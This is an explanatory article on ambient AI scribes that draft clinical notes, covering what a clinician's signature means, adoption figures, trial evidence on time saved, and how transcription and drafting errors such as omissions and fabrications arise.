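# Ambient AI scribes and clinician sign-off on AI-drafted medical records

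## What a clinical note is for and what a signature on it means

An ambient AI scribe is software that records the conversation between a patient and a clinician and drafts the clinical note from it. British sources often call this software ambient voice technology. The clinician reviews the draft, corrects it where necessary and signs it, which makes it part of the patient's medical record. Health systems ran pilots in 2023, and by 2026 many used the software routinely. Clinicians who use it no longer write most of the text they sign, which raises the question of how much a later reader can still infer from the signature about what happened in the visit. The answer depends partly on what notes and signatures were like before the software arrived, when they were already imperfect.

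### The note and its readers

The usual order of a visit note goes back to 1968, when the American physician Lawrence Weed introduced the SOAP format, which stands for subjective, objective, assessment and plan. Chen, Leung and Bajra (2026), in *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes*, trace how later systems built it into the electronic health record (EHR), the computer system that holds a patient's notes, results, orders and medication lists. For a patient with a cough, the subjective part holds the patient's own account, such as three weeks of coughing that is worse at night. The objective part holds examination findings, such as a wheeze, and test results, such as a normal chest X-ray. The assessment is the clinician's judgment (probable asthma), and the plan is what follows from it (an inhaler and a return visit in a month).

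These parts come from different places. The patient speaks the history aloud, but the clinician hears the wheeze through a stethoscope, reads the X-ray report in the EHR, and may never say aloud the reasoning behind "probable asthma". A recording of the conversation therefore covers some parts of the note much better than others.

Notes also vary widely in length. Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, interviewed 45 clinicians, managers, secretaries and vendors about a pilot in the English Midlands. One general practitioner said that less experienced colleagues write paragraphs where more experienced ones write a couple of lines.

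The oldest use of a clinical note is to remind the clinician at the next visit of what he or she found and thought at this one, and a couple of lines may be enough for that. A specialist who has never met the patient, or a colleague covering for the evening, needs more detail to understand what the first clinician did and why. The note also supports billing, at least in the United States, where insurers check claims against the record. In interviews for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), clinicians described adding the severity of an illness, the time spent and the options discussed, because the billing level depends on them. The note is also evidence in a dispute. A physician may well have discussed a decision with the patient, but that is hard to show without a note. *Medico-legal issues related to emergency physicians' documentation in Canadian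 emergency departments* (2023) examined medico-legal cases and found gaps most often in the record of assessment and investigation, and commonly in the record of discussions with patients and families.

Chen and colleagues group payment and legal proof under one heading and add patient education as another aim, since many patients can now read their own notes. These uses conflict, because text that satisfies an insurer or a lawyer can make it hard for the clinician to find the two lines they need a month later. A 2019 systematic review by Colicchio and Cimino, which Chen and colleagues discuss, suggested that EHR notes often fail to show how the clinician connected the patient's problems.

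### What signing does

A note is a draft until the clinician signs it. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* (2021) describes a hospital where only the author could view a progress note before it was signed. Signing releases the note into the record under the clinician's name, and everyone who opens it afterwards reads it as that clinician's account of the visit.

A US federal regulation for hospitals, *42 CFR 482.24*, requires the person responsible for a service to authenticate each entry about it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the large public insurance programs, explained in its *Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (2009) that each author must take a specific action to verify that the entry is theirs, or that they are responsible for it, and that it is accurate. A physician cannot authenticate text before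 it is transcribed, and failing to object within a set time does not count as authentication. Physicians also may not give their signature codes to anyone else. The hospital must be able to show how its EHR prevents alterations after the author signs. A later correction is normally an amendment, a dated addition that leaves the original text in place.

For payment purposes, CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024) describes a handwritten signature as a mark signifying "knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". Medicare may deny a claim that lacks a valid signature. The *Scribe FAQ* from the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) quotes another CMS instruction, which states that by signing, the clinician affirms that the note adequately documents the care provided.

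Accuracy and adequacy are slightly different standards. A note that records six weeks of coughing instead of three could support the bill and still be wrong. The hospital guidelines also allow the signer to verify either that the entry is his or her own or merely that he or she is responsible for it. The signature has therefore long been a claim about the note's content, without guaranteeing that the signer chose the words.

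### How clinicians produced notes before AI

Dictation only slightly weakened the link between the signer and the words. The clinician speaks the note after the visit, a typist or speech-recognition program transcribes it, and the clinician signs the result. The clinician still chooses the content, order and phrasing. One hospital doctor told Cresswell and colleagues that dictating a letter was a way of thinking, in which one remembers the case, goes over the facts and distils them into a narrative. The weakness was that busy doctors sometimes signed the typed page without reading it. The ban on authenticating text before it is transcribed presumably exists because some hospitals allowed something similar.

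The change is larger with a human scribe, who attends the visit, writes the note for the clinician, and decides what to include and how to word it. The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, neither supports nor prohibits the use of scribes. Its *Documentation Assistance Provided By Scribes* lists the physician's failure to verify what the scribe entered among the risks.

Delegated notes of the same visit can differ widely depending on who writes them. In a 2017 simulation, *Use of Simulation Based on an Electronic Health Records Environment*, five scribes documented the same three staged visits. The number of separate facts in their notes differed two- to fourfold for a single visit. Of all the facts recorded, 26% appeared in only one scribe's note, and in one case two scribes recorded examination findings that were not in the simulation. Five scribes are too few to establish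 a general rate of such differences. A later reader may not know that a scribe was involved, because CMS does not require the scribe's signature or a statement of who transcribed the entry.

When a clinician uses a template, part of the note's wording comes from people who were not at the visit. The template supplies headings and standard phrases, and pulls laboratory values or medication lists from the EHR. For the patient with the cough, a template for a normal examination might insert "lungs clear", and that phrase stays in the note unless the clinician changes it to record the wheeze. The signer's role is to choose the template and notice where its text does not fit the patient.

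Clinicians also copy extensively from earlier notes. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) analyzed 104 million notes that one Pennsylvania health system produced for adult patients between 2015 and 2020. They counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By that measure, 50.1% of about 33 billion words were duplicates, and 45.9% of the duplicated text came from a different author. The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in notes written in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. The method misses paraphrase, so the true amount of repetition is probably higher, but shared templates may inflate the proportion attributed to other authors. Steinkamp and colleagues attribute the copying to the EHR rather than to carelessness. In their view, clinicians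 copy because the EHR requires a new document for every encounter, and copying is the main way to keep old but important facts visible.

Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, studied 60,127 daily notes written in one intensive care unit between 2017 and 2022, using their hospital's EHR, which logs the origin of every character. In notes by residents, who are physicians in training, 50% of the text was copied, 34% came from templates, and the author had typed or dictated the remaining 16%. In notes by attending physicians, their seniors, 17% was copied, 57% came from templates, and 26% was typed or dictated. When the team read 173 of the residents' notes by hand, 46% had an assessment and plan that contained another author's text, and in 18 notes someone else had written the entire physical examination. Copying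 is convenient in intensive care because the same patient needs a new note every day, and clinic notes may well contain less copied text. Even so, a resident in that unit who signed a note had on average composed about a sixth of it, and the copied part could carry old mistakes forward.

### A visit with an ambient AI scribe

Cresswell and colleagues define an ambient scribe as a system that records the consultation, converts the speech to text, and uses a large language model (the kind of program behind AI chatbots) to extract clinical information, write summaries and fill in the EHR. *AI Scribes in Health Care* (Leung, Coristine and Benis, 2025) includes the clinician's review, revision and approval in its description. While dictation software writes down what the speaker says, an ambient scribe selects what goes in the note, leaving out small talk and grouping related details that came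 up far apart. In an example from Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026), a patient reports chest pain early on, talks about family news and then mentions being short of breath, and the software puts the two symptoms together in the note.

At the English sites, clinicians typically greeted the patient, asked for explicit consent and only then started recording. Medical Economics recommends that US practices give a brief spoken notice at the start and end of each recording, and reports that fewer than 10% of patients declined in a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles. Once recording starts, the patient with the cough sees a phone or computer within range of the conversation and a clinician who mostly looks up instead of typing.

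A wheeze enters the recording only if the clinician mentions it, so clinicians learn to announce their findings and reasoning as they go. The patient may notice some odd phrasing as a result. One general practitioner told Cresswell and colleagues about speaking "as if there was a ghost in the room" and becoming more robotic. Others thought reasoning aloud was good practice and made things clearer for the patient too.

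After the patient leaves, the clinician stops the recording and the draft appears. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025), a Canadian test of six products, found that nearly all of them produced a SOAP note in about a minute after a standardized 15-minute visit. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and adds what the software missed or could not have known, such as a drug dose that nobody mentioned. If the scribe is a separate phone app, the clinician also copies the text into the EHR by hand. The clinician then signs the note. The patient sees none of this but may read the signed note later.

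Clinicians decide how thoroughly to review and edit an AI draft before signing it. Many in the English pilot spent substantial time cutting, rearranging and adding to the text. But at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), no technical mechanism ensures that a physician has read the note before signing it, according to Medical Economics.

### From writing to judging

A clinician who dictates composes the account and then checks someone else's typing, whereas an ambient scribe selects and words the account and the clinician judges the text afterwards. Chen and colleagues seem to overstate the change a little when they call it a break with the past, on the ground that earlier tools took over documentation whereas AI may take over the thinking as well. A human scribe also selects and words the account, and AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, had already reported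 the worry that scribes might harm clinical reasoning. Unlike a human scribe in the room, though, the software has only the sound, so it can't see the clinician listen to the chest. A health system can also give the software to all its clinicians without hiring an assistant for each, so this arrangement can become the normal way to produce a note.

It is still unclear what clinicians lose when they stop writing their own notes. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at UCSF, told Medical Economics that while typing a note he would sometimes realize he had forgotten to ask whether a patient with a wheeze had a pet at home. He suspects that reading a draft is less active than writing one. A few clinicians in the English pilot found that the generated summaries, unlike their own notes, did not help them recall the visit. These are impressions from a handful of doctors, but they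 matter for review because the clinician has to check the draft against their memory of the visit.

Suppose the draft for the patient with the cough gives six weeks instead of three. If the clinician notices and corrects the number, the error stays out of the record. If the clinician misses it and signs, it becomes the clinician's own statement, and the next doctor has no particular reason to doubt it. Errors counted in drafts therefore measure the software's performance alone, while errors counted in signed notes also depend on the clinician's review. Most studies have counted errors only in drafts, so their figures cannot be used as the error rate of the signed record.

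## How AI scribes spread, and what they have saved

Health systems adopted ambient AI scribes mainly to reduce the time clinicians spend on notes and the exhaustion that goes with it. US physicians average 2.3 hours of documentation for every eight hours of patient care, according to *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026). How much of this time a scribe saves matters for sign-off, because checking the draft uses up some of the saving.

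### From pilots to routine use

In the spring of 2023, the Paris company Nabla launched a browser extension that transcribed a visit and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to turn the transcript into a note. An early user, a physician at a county jail in Florida, told Quartz (*AI has come to the doctor's office*, 2023) that he had wanted such a machine for 15 to 20 years.

The Permanente Medical Group, whose physicians treat Kaiser Permanente's patients in Northern California, soon tried scribes on a much larger scale. Tierney and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 3,400 physicians had used a scribe in about 303,000 visits over ten weeks. Their second report, from 2025, covered about 2.5 million visits over roughly a year. *Beyond human ears*, a review of the risks of AI scribes, gives matching figures for one large system, with more than 7,000 physicians over 14 months.

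The time saved there is less certain. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, writes that 7,000 Kaiser Permanente physicians saved nearly 16,000 hours in ten weeks, but she seems to have combined the two reports, since the figure of 7,000 physicians is for the longer period. The saving was about 23 seconds a visit if the hours are also for that period, or more than three minutes if they are for the first ten weeks.

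Other countries followed. Cresswell and colleagues evaluated an English pilot that put an EHR-integrated scribe into general practices and hospitals, and the Canadian test of six products shows that several vendors were competing there by 2025. Ekstrom's sample of published rollouts includes one among allied health professionals in Australian private practice. These studies show that clinicians in each country use scribes, but not how common the practice is. The best national figures come from the United States.

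### How many clinicians use them

Two researchers at Emory University made the most detailed independent count, in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). They started from a list of health systems that had installed, or were installing, at least one of twelve ambient products sold through Epic, the largest EHR vendor in the United States. In June 2025, 1,744 of the 2,784 hospitals that used Epic (62.6%) belonged to such a system. Three products (Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor) accounted for more than 80% of the installations.

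That percentage can suggest wider use than the study shows. A hospital counts as an adopter if its parent system has the software anywhere, even in a few clinics. The study also left out hospitals that use other EHRs. Epic's customers are only 42.4% of US hospitals, so the known adopters make up about 27% of the national total. Finances also seem to affect adoption. After adjustment for other characteristics, 70.2% of nonprofit hospitals had adopted a scribe, compared with 28.8% of for-profit ones, and hospitals with better operating margins were more likely to have one.

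Surveys of physicians give much lower figures. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which began in January 2026, surveyed 1,692 physicians. Of those who answered the question, 28% used AI to document billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. Doximity, a professional network for physicians, surveyed 3,151 members at about the same time, and 29% used AI for voice-based documentation, according to TechTarget's *Survey: AI uptake highest among neurologists, GI physicians*. The Association's more widely quoted figure of 81% covers any awareness or use of AI in practice, including summaries of medical research.

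Nearly two-thirds of Epic hospitals have the software but fewer than a third of physicians use it, partly because some physicians who have access to it don't use it. All 43 health systems in a survey led by Duke Health were doing something with ambient notes, but only 53% reported a high level of success with AI for documentation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting*. In TechTarget's *How health systems are winning over late adopters of AI scribes*, the chief medical information officer of a system in upstate New York describes some colleagues who have used the software heavily since the first day and others who, two years on, still prefer to type or dictate. He was speaking on a panel organized by a scribe vendor, which if anything makes his account of the holdouts more credible.

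Even so, the absolute numbers were large by late 2026. *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules* (PYMNTS) reports that Abridge handles more than 100 million conversations a year, and that Cleveland Clinic used a rival product, Ambience, in more than 3.5 million visits in its first year. Neither figure is an independent count. A November 2026 Doximity survey, reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026), found that more than half of physicians use AI every day, though that again includes uses such as searching the literature.

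### Two randomized trials

Most of this expansion happened before anyone had published a randomized trial. Two trials appeared at the end of 2025, both in *NEJM AI*, a sister journal of the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), to DAX Copilot, Nabla or their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran for two months from November 2024 and covered 14 specialties. The main outcome was the time spent writing each note. Surveys measured burnout and stress (with the Mini-Z questionnaire), task load (the mental demands of the work) and exhaustion. The table gives each scribe's result relative to usual care, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. An interval that includes zero is compatible with no effect.

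| Outcome | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time writing each note | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Mini-Z, 10 to 50, higher is better | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |
| Task load, 0 to 400, lower is better | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion, 0 to 4, lower is better | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

Only Nabla clearly saved time, and the saving was small. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that physicians with Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds a note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a drop of 41 seconds. The control group, which had no scribe, became 18 seconds faster. The difference is 23 seconds a note, or under eight minutes for a day with twenty notes.

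Physicians used DAX Copilot in only 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%, but the trial compared the groups as assigned, so the average saving includes visits without a scribe. If all the time saved in the Nabla group came from visits in which physicians used the software, the saving would be closer to 80 seconds for each of those visits.

DAX Copilot saved almost no time, yet its users reported less task load and exhaustion than the control group. Scribes could relieve strain in some way other than saving time. But the physicians knew whether they had received a scribe, and people who have just been given a tool they wanted may answer a survey more favorably. The UCLA team calls for larger trials to confirm the survey results.

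Afshar and colleagues used a stepped-wedge design, in which every participant eventually gets the tool, at a randomly assigned time. Researchers can then compare clinicians who have the scribe with those still waiting for it, and compare each clinician's work before and after getting it. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* summarizes the results for 66 practitioners at clinics in two US states over 24 weeks. The practitioners wrote 71,487 notes, 38% of them with the scribe.

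Time spent on notes fell by about 22 minutes a day, with a confidence interval of roughly 10 to 33 minutes. A combined score for exhaustion and disengagement from other people fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Professional fulfillment rose by 0.14 points, which was below the threshold for a meaningful improvement. After-hours work seemed to fall by half an hour a day, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the top 3% of daily observations, so a few very long days may have produced it. Professional coders also judged the diagnosis codes used for billing to be more accurate with the scribe.

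The two trials agree fairly well on exhaustion but less well on time. They took place in different settings, and one measured time per note while the other measured it per day, so their results cannot simply be averaged.

### The study of five health systems

Rotenstein and colleagues used data from June 2023 to August 2025 on 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems. They could not randomize access to a scribe, so they compared the 1,809 clinicians who received it with the 6,772 who did not. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the group without access from the change in the group with access, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

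In the raw figures, adopters' documentation time fell from 2.68 to 2.57 hours per eight hours of scheduled patient care, while their colleagues' rose from 2.55 to 2.66. The adopters' own time fell by less than seven minutes, but relative to their colleagues it fell by about 13. The full statistical model, which also accounts for when each clinician received access and how many patients they saw, raises the estimate to 16 minutes.

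Total time in the EHR fell by 13.4 minutes per eight hours of scheduled patients, a relative reduction of 3%. Documentation time fell by 10%. *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, the announcement from Mass General Brigham, one of the participating systems, describes the reductions in minutes as daily, which is right only for a clinician with eight hours of scheduled patients in a day. EHR work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

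Adopters also delivered about half a visit more per week than expected from the comparison group. Weekly visits actually fell in both groups, but they fell less among adopters, so few patients would have noticed shorter waits. The estimated extra revenue was $167 per adopter per month, from additional visits, higher billing levels, or both. This estimate does not subtract the cost of the software.

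Here too, many clinicians who had a scribe did not use it regularly. Only 577 of the 1,809 adopters, or 32%, used it in at least half of their visits. This figure may be somewhat low, because some vendors could not supply usage data and the researchers had none for 452 adopters. Among adopters with usage data, the share was 43%.

Heavy users saved more time, cutting documentation by 27 minutes and total EHR time by 21 minutes per eight scheduled hours. They also delivered one extra visit a week. Primary care clinicians saved 25 minutes of EHR time, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants saved 39. Surgical specialists showed no clear change in EHR time. Residents saved the most, nearly two hours, but only 37 of them had a scribe, which is too few to generalize to other residents.

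### Why the estimates differ

Hospitals often report larger savings than these. According to the American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), time in notes per appointment fell 27% at Intermountain Health in Utah. That figure covers only clinicians who used the tool in ten or more encounters, so it excludes those who tried it a few times and gave up, who are probably the ones it helped least. Jefferson Health in Philadelphia reported that clinicians closed charts up to 39% faster and did up to 16.6% less work after hours (Bruce, 2026, *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*). These "up to" figures are the best results among several, so the averages must be lower.

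Without a control group, it is hard to tell how much of the time saved is due to the software. In a before-and-after study of the Nabla physicians at UCLA, all 41 seconds would have appeared to come from the software, but judging by the control group, 18 of them would probably have been saved anyway. Clinicians may speed up because of a new template, a quieter season or because they know someone is measuring them.

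Self-selection can bias results even when there is a comparison group. At four of the five systems that Rotenstein and colleagues studied, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe. Those who adopted one had been spending more time in the EHR than their colleagues (7.36 hours against 7.03 per eight scheduled hours), so they had more to gain, and some might have cut their workload in other ways. The researchers' model controls for stable differences between individuals but not for a change that coincided with adoption. The same caution applies to heavy users, because frequent use may save time, but clinicians who find that the tool saves them time will also use it more often.

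A randomized trial removes the self-selection, but the UCLA trial lasted only two months, including the winter holidays, and physicians may still have been learning to use the scribes. A longer observational study can follow people past that stage. HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) cites a saving of more than half an hour a day after a year for the heaviest users in the five-system study, though Rotenstein and colleagues consider their estimates most robust for the first five months.

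Study design seems to matter less here than one might expect. Documentation time fell 10% across the five systems, close to the 9.5% fall in the Nabla arm at UCLA. The outliers are the results from single sites and selected users.

Those smaller studies also affect pooled estimates. Ekstrom discusses a 2026 meta-analysis of 23 studies, which combined 14 of them and found that AI tools reduced documentation workload by 0.71 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.93). This is a fairly large effect, since a standard deviation measures how much clinicians ordinarily differ from one another. The 16 minutes in the five-system study come to only about 0.15 standard deviations of the adopters' documentation time. The meta-analysis reported that results varied considerably between studies and that their methodological quality was generally low. Combining many uncontrolled studies narrows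 the confidence interval, but the estimate may still be too high.

A second meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026), is more cautious. It estimates that documentation time fell by 0.24 standard deviations, with an interval from a reduction of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61, and rates the certainty as low. For burnout, the range that would probably contain the effect at a new site includes zero. Most of the studies tested only two products, Abridge and DAX Copilot.

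Taken together, the better studies suggest that AI scribes save the average clinician with access roughly a tenth of their documentation time, and save those who use them most perhaps a fifth.

### Why clinicians value a tool that saves little time

Many clinicians are much more enthusiastic than these numbers suggest. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025) surveyed clinicians at six US health systems before they received a scribe and again after 30 days. The share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. The participants were volunteers, there was no control group, and only 60% of those who enrolled completed both surveys, so the true effect is probably smaller.

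The largest improvements, measured on ten-point scales, were in the mental load of writing notes (2.64 points) and the ability to give patients undivided attention (2.05 points), while the burnout score improved by only 0.47. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-system study, told Mass General Brigham that the modest time savings were unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout that others had found.

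Mara Gordon (2026), a family physician in New Jersey, writes in *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* that her scribe saves her time, but that she values it more because she no longer has to talk and take notes at once and can make eye contact with the patient. A clinician without a scribe has to type during the conversation or remember the details until there is time to write them down, perhaps after several more patients. A scribe removes that burden even if the clinician later spends as long on the note as before.

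General practitioners in the United Kingdom report something similar. In the survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 70% of the 141 users said the scribe reduced their mental workload during the consultation, and 80% said it reduced documentation time. Only three thought it increased their mental workload, but people who dislike a tool tend to stop using it and so drop out of a sample of users.

There is less evidence from patients. Ekstrom examined six published evaluations of scribes in routine use, and none had measured communication between patient and clinician with a validated instrument. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that patients in 14 emergency departments in one health system gave clinicians higher ratings for listening when a scribe was in use. With a scribe, clinicians there also completed notes 3.4 hours earlier for admitted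 patients and 6.0 hours earlier for those sent home. An earlier note can help the next clinician even if it took just as long to write.

In KFF Health News's *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*, Robert Wachter of UCSF says scribes are "part of keeping doctors happy". He says many health systems have relaxed their demand for a direct financial return because recruiting and retaining doctors costs so much. By that reasoning, a scribe that returns only $167 a month can still be worth buying.

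### Time saved and time for review

The time savings in the EHR logs probably already account for the time clinicians spend reading and correcting drafts, at least where they do so inside the EHR. But the logs don't show whether a clinician checked a draft carefully or just scrolled to the signature button. Two clinics could therefore report the same saving, one because its drafts needed little correction and the other because its clinicians barely read them.

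The average saving leaves little time for a more careful check. Nabla saved physicians at UCLA an average of 23 seconds per note, enough to read about 90 words at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. If they had not been reading their drafts closely, starting to do so could easily have used up the whole saving. They had reason to read closely, since they reported that the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies.

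*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation study in primary care, reported that using a scribe reduced documentation time by 69.1%. Documentation took up 36.3% of a simulated visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one. But once the researchers included the time for reviewing and editing the draft, the total length of the visit was not significantly shorter.

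Clinicians may also spend some of the saved time on other tasks. In the five-system study, documentation time fell slightly more than total EHR time. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent part of the difference checking notes for accuracy, answering patient messages or following up test results, but they did not measure this directly.

For some clinicians, the corrections outweigh the benefit. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente in Oakland, told HealthDay that the scribe his employer introduced was "not super useful" because it missed emotional tone. With a manic patient, how something is said can matter more than the words. He and his colleagues end up correcting the notes. Gordon reads every draft carefully before signing and almost always edits it to make her reasoning clearer, even when the facts are right.

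That habit depends on having time for it. Gordon worries that health systems will push doctors to fill whatever time the scribe saves with more patients. Eileen Kim, an internist at the University of California, San Diego, described to her an overburdened doctor who adopts the tool as a solution and then has no time to review its notes adequately. The five-system study gives only limited cause for alarm so far, since none of the systems required clinicians to book extra patients in return for a scribe, and the increase was half a visit a week. But if a practice had to recover the cost of the software through extra visits, its clinicians would have more drafts to check and less time for each.

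## How a draft note is made and what can go wrong in it

A clinician with little time to check a draft needs to know where it is likely to be wrong, which depends on how the software produces it. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes a chain of steps, each working only from the output of the one before. The language model that writes the note receives only text that another program made from a recording of the visit, so an early mistake can carry through to the draft.

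### From the visit to a transcript

An ambient scribe first records the visit through a microphone in a phone, tablet or laptop. The recording misses anything that makes no sound, such as a patient pointing to the knee that hurts. It may also miss words when people talk over each other or turn away. The 2019 paper *Challenges of developing a digital scribe to reduce clinical documentation burden* noted that clinicians and patients are unlikely to face the microphone, partly because they move around the room during a physical examination.

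A speech recognition program then turns the recording into a transcript, the word-for-word text from which the software writes the note. The program chooses words based partly on the sounds and partly on which words usually occur together. The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words the program replaced, left out or inserted, divided by the number actually spoken. The 2019 paper cited rates of 35% or more for simulated medical conversations. Programs have improved a great deal since then. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on dictated orthodontic records in which the best commercial system had an error rate of 5.4%, compared with about 6% for professional human transcribers, though a single person dictating is easier to transcribe than a conversation.

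The word error rate also gives every word equal weight. In the orthodontic test, one system changed the minimum time for wearing a facemask from 16 hours a day to ten minutes. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, points out in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* that "do" and "don't" sound very similar. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* describes tests in which Google and Amazon systems got sounds such as "mm-hm" (yes) and "uh-uh" (no) wrong more than 90% of the time, usually by deleting or distorting them. If the doctor asks about chest pain and the patient answers "uh-uh", that sound may be the only evidence that the patient said no.

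Scribes can also get drug names wrong. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe using a scribe in an Amsterdam cardiology department, where it turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into *plantenzorg*, the Dutch for plant care. O'Kane and colleagues report that word error rates are also higher for Black patients than for white patients, by a margin that varies between systems. In *Decoding disparities*, which tested Amazon's software on home nursing visits, the gap appeared even for filler words such as "um".

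Speech recognition can also produce words when nobody is talking. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), earlier research on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, found text unsupported by the audio in about 1% of transcriptions, and more often in recordings with long pauses. When other researchers ran one version of Whisper on recordings without speech, it produced text for 40.3% of them, often repeated acknowledgments or phrases typical of subtitles. Medical visits contain long pauses, for instance while the doctor listens to the patient's chest.

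The software also has to work out who is speaking. It groups stretches of speech that seem to come from the same voice and labels each voice as the clinician, the patient or someone else. A wrong label can change the meaning even when every word is correct. Kuhn gives the example of a clinician's question recorded as the patient's statement, so "Any chest pain?" could become a report of chest pain. In *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, Google's NotebookLM attributed 2.2% of words to the wrong speaker, and better audio roughly halved such errors.

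*Domain-Aware Speaker Diarization On African-Accented English* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty of clinical recordings to speakers taking turns quickly and often talking over each other. Relatives in the room add more voices. In the British survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 38% of the general practitioners who used a scribe reported more errors when several patients or carers were present. But Hoekman, Mehri and colleagues (2026) found no such effect in *Three Ambient Listening Systems in Simulated Dutch-Language Multispeaker and Multidialect Clinical Encounters*. Drafts of visits with a talkative companion scored 4.09 out of 5 on average, against 3.98 for ordinary visits. The speakers were hospital staff reading from scripts in a quiet room, who probably interrupted each other less than a real family would. Visits in a regional dialect scored lowest, at 3.77.

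### From transcript to draft

The language model receives the transcript and instructions about the note's format. It then builds the draft piece by piece, each time adding text that is likely to follow what is already there. O'Kane and colleagues point out that, unlike transcription, this step requires judgment about what is clinically relevant and what the writer can safely leave out.

The model has to leave out much of what is said in a visit. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, studied rehabilitation sessions in which therapists wrote about one word for every thirteen spoken. In a public collection of simulated visits, mostly in general medicine, the notes had about one word for every two and a half spoken. There is no single correct way to decide what to keep, and products differ in what they keep. O'Kane and colleagues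 cite a comparison in which only 35.8% of statements were consistent across scribes for the same visit.

The model also sorts the text under the note's headings, and the heading can change what a statement means. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same recorded and scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. In one consultation, the draft listed a temperature the patient had taken at home among the vital signs, as if someone at the clinic had measured it, and gave an impossible value of 13.7°C. In another, the clinician named sudden weight gain as a reason to call urgently, but the draft attached it to the routine instruction about booking an appointment.

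Some omissions seem to come from the note's format. One of the three products repeatedly left out a diagnosis that the clinician had stated. For example, a clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the draft included the advice for gastroenteritis but not the diagnosis. Fox and colleagues attribute this omission to the product's formatting because it happened with both of its note templates.

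Some scribes also use the patient's existing record. Meijer and de Jong use one built into Epic, their hospital's EHR. When a patient mentions a "diuretic", the software can find the prescription and write "furosemide 20 mg once daily". The scribes that Fox and colleagues tested had no access to patient records and sometimes made up missing details. When a patient's name was inaudible, one draft gave the name as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. When a patient said the pain had started yesterday, another draft gave a calendar date calculated from the day of the test.

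Giving the scribe access to the patient's record would prevent many of these inventions but could introduce a different error. If the medication list still includes furosemide that the patient stopped taking last week, the draft may give a precise dose as if the patient still took it. Fox and colleagues could not test what happens when the record and the conversation disagree.

### Four kinds of error

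An omission is something established in the visit that should be in the note but isn't. A fabrication, which most studies call a hallucination, is a statement in the note with no basis in the visit. A misattribution is something said in the visit that the note assigns to the wrong person, time or condition. An unsupported inference is a conclusion in the note that goes beyond what was said or done.

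A reviewer can tell the last three apart by looking for the source of a draft sentence in the visit. If nothing in the visit could have led to the sentence, it is a fabrication. If the draft says the patient had a cancer that was actually the patient's mother's, the error is a misattribution. If the sentence has the right person, time and condition but claims more than the visit supports, it is an unsupported inference. To find omissions, the reviewer starts from the visit and looks for each important fact in the draft.

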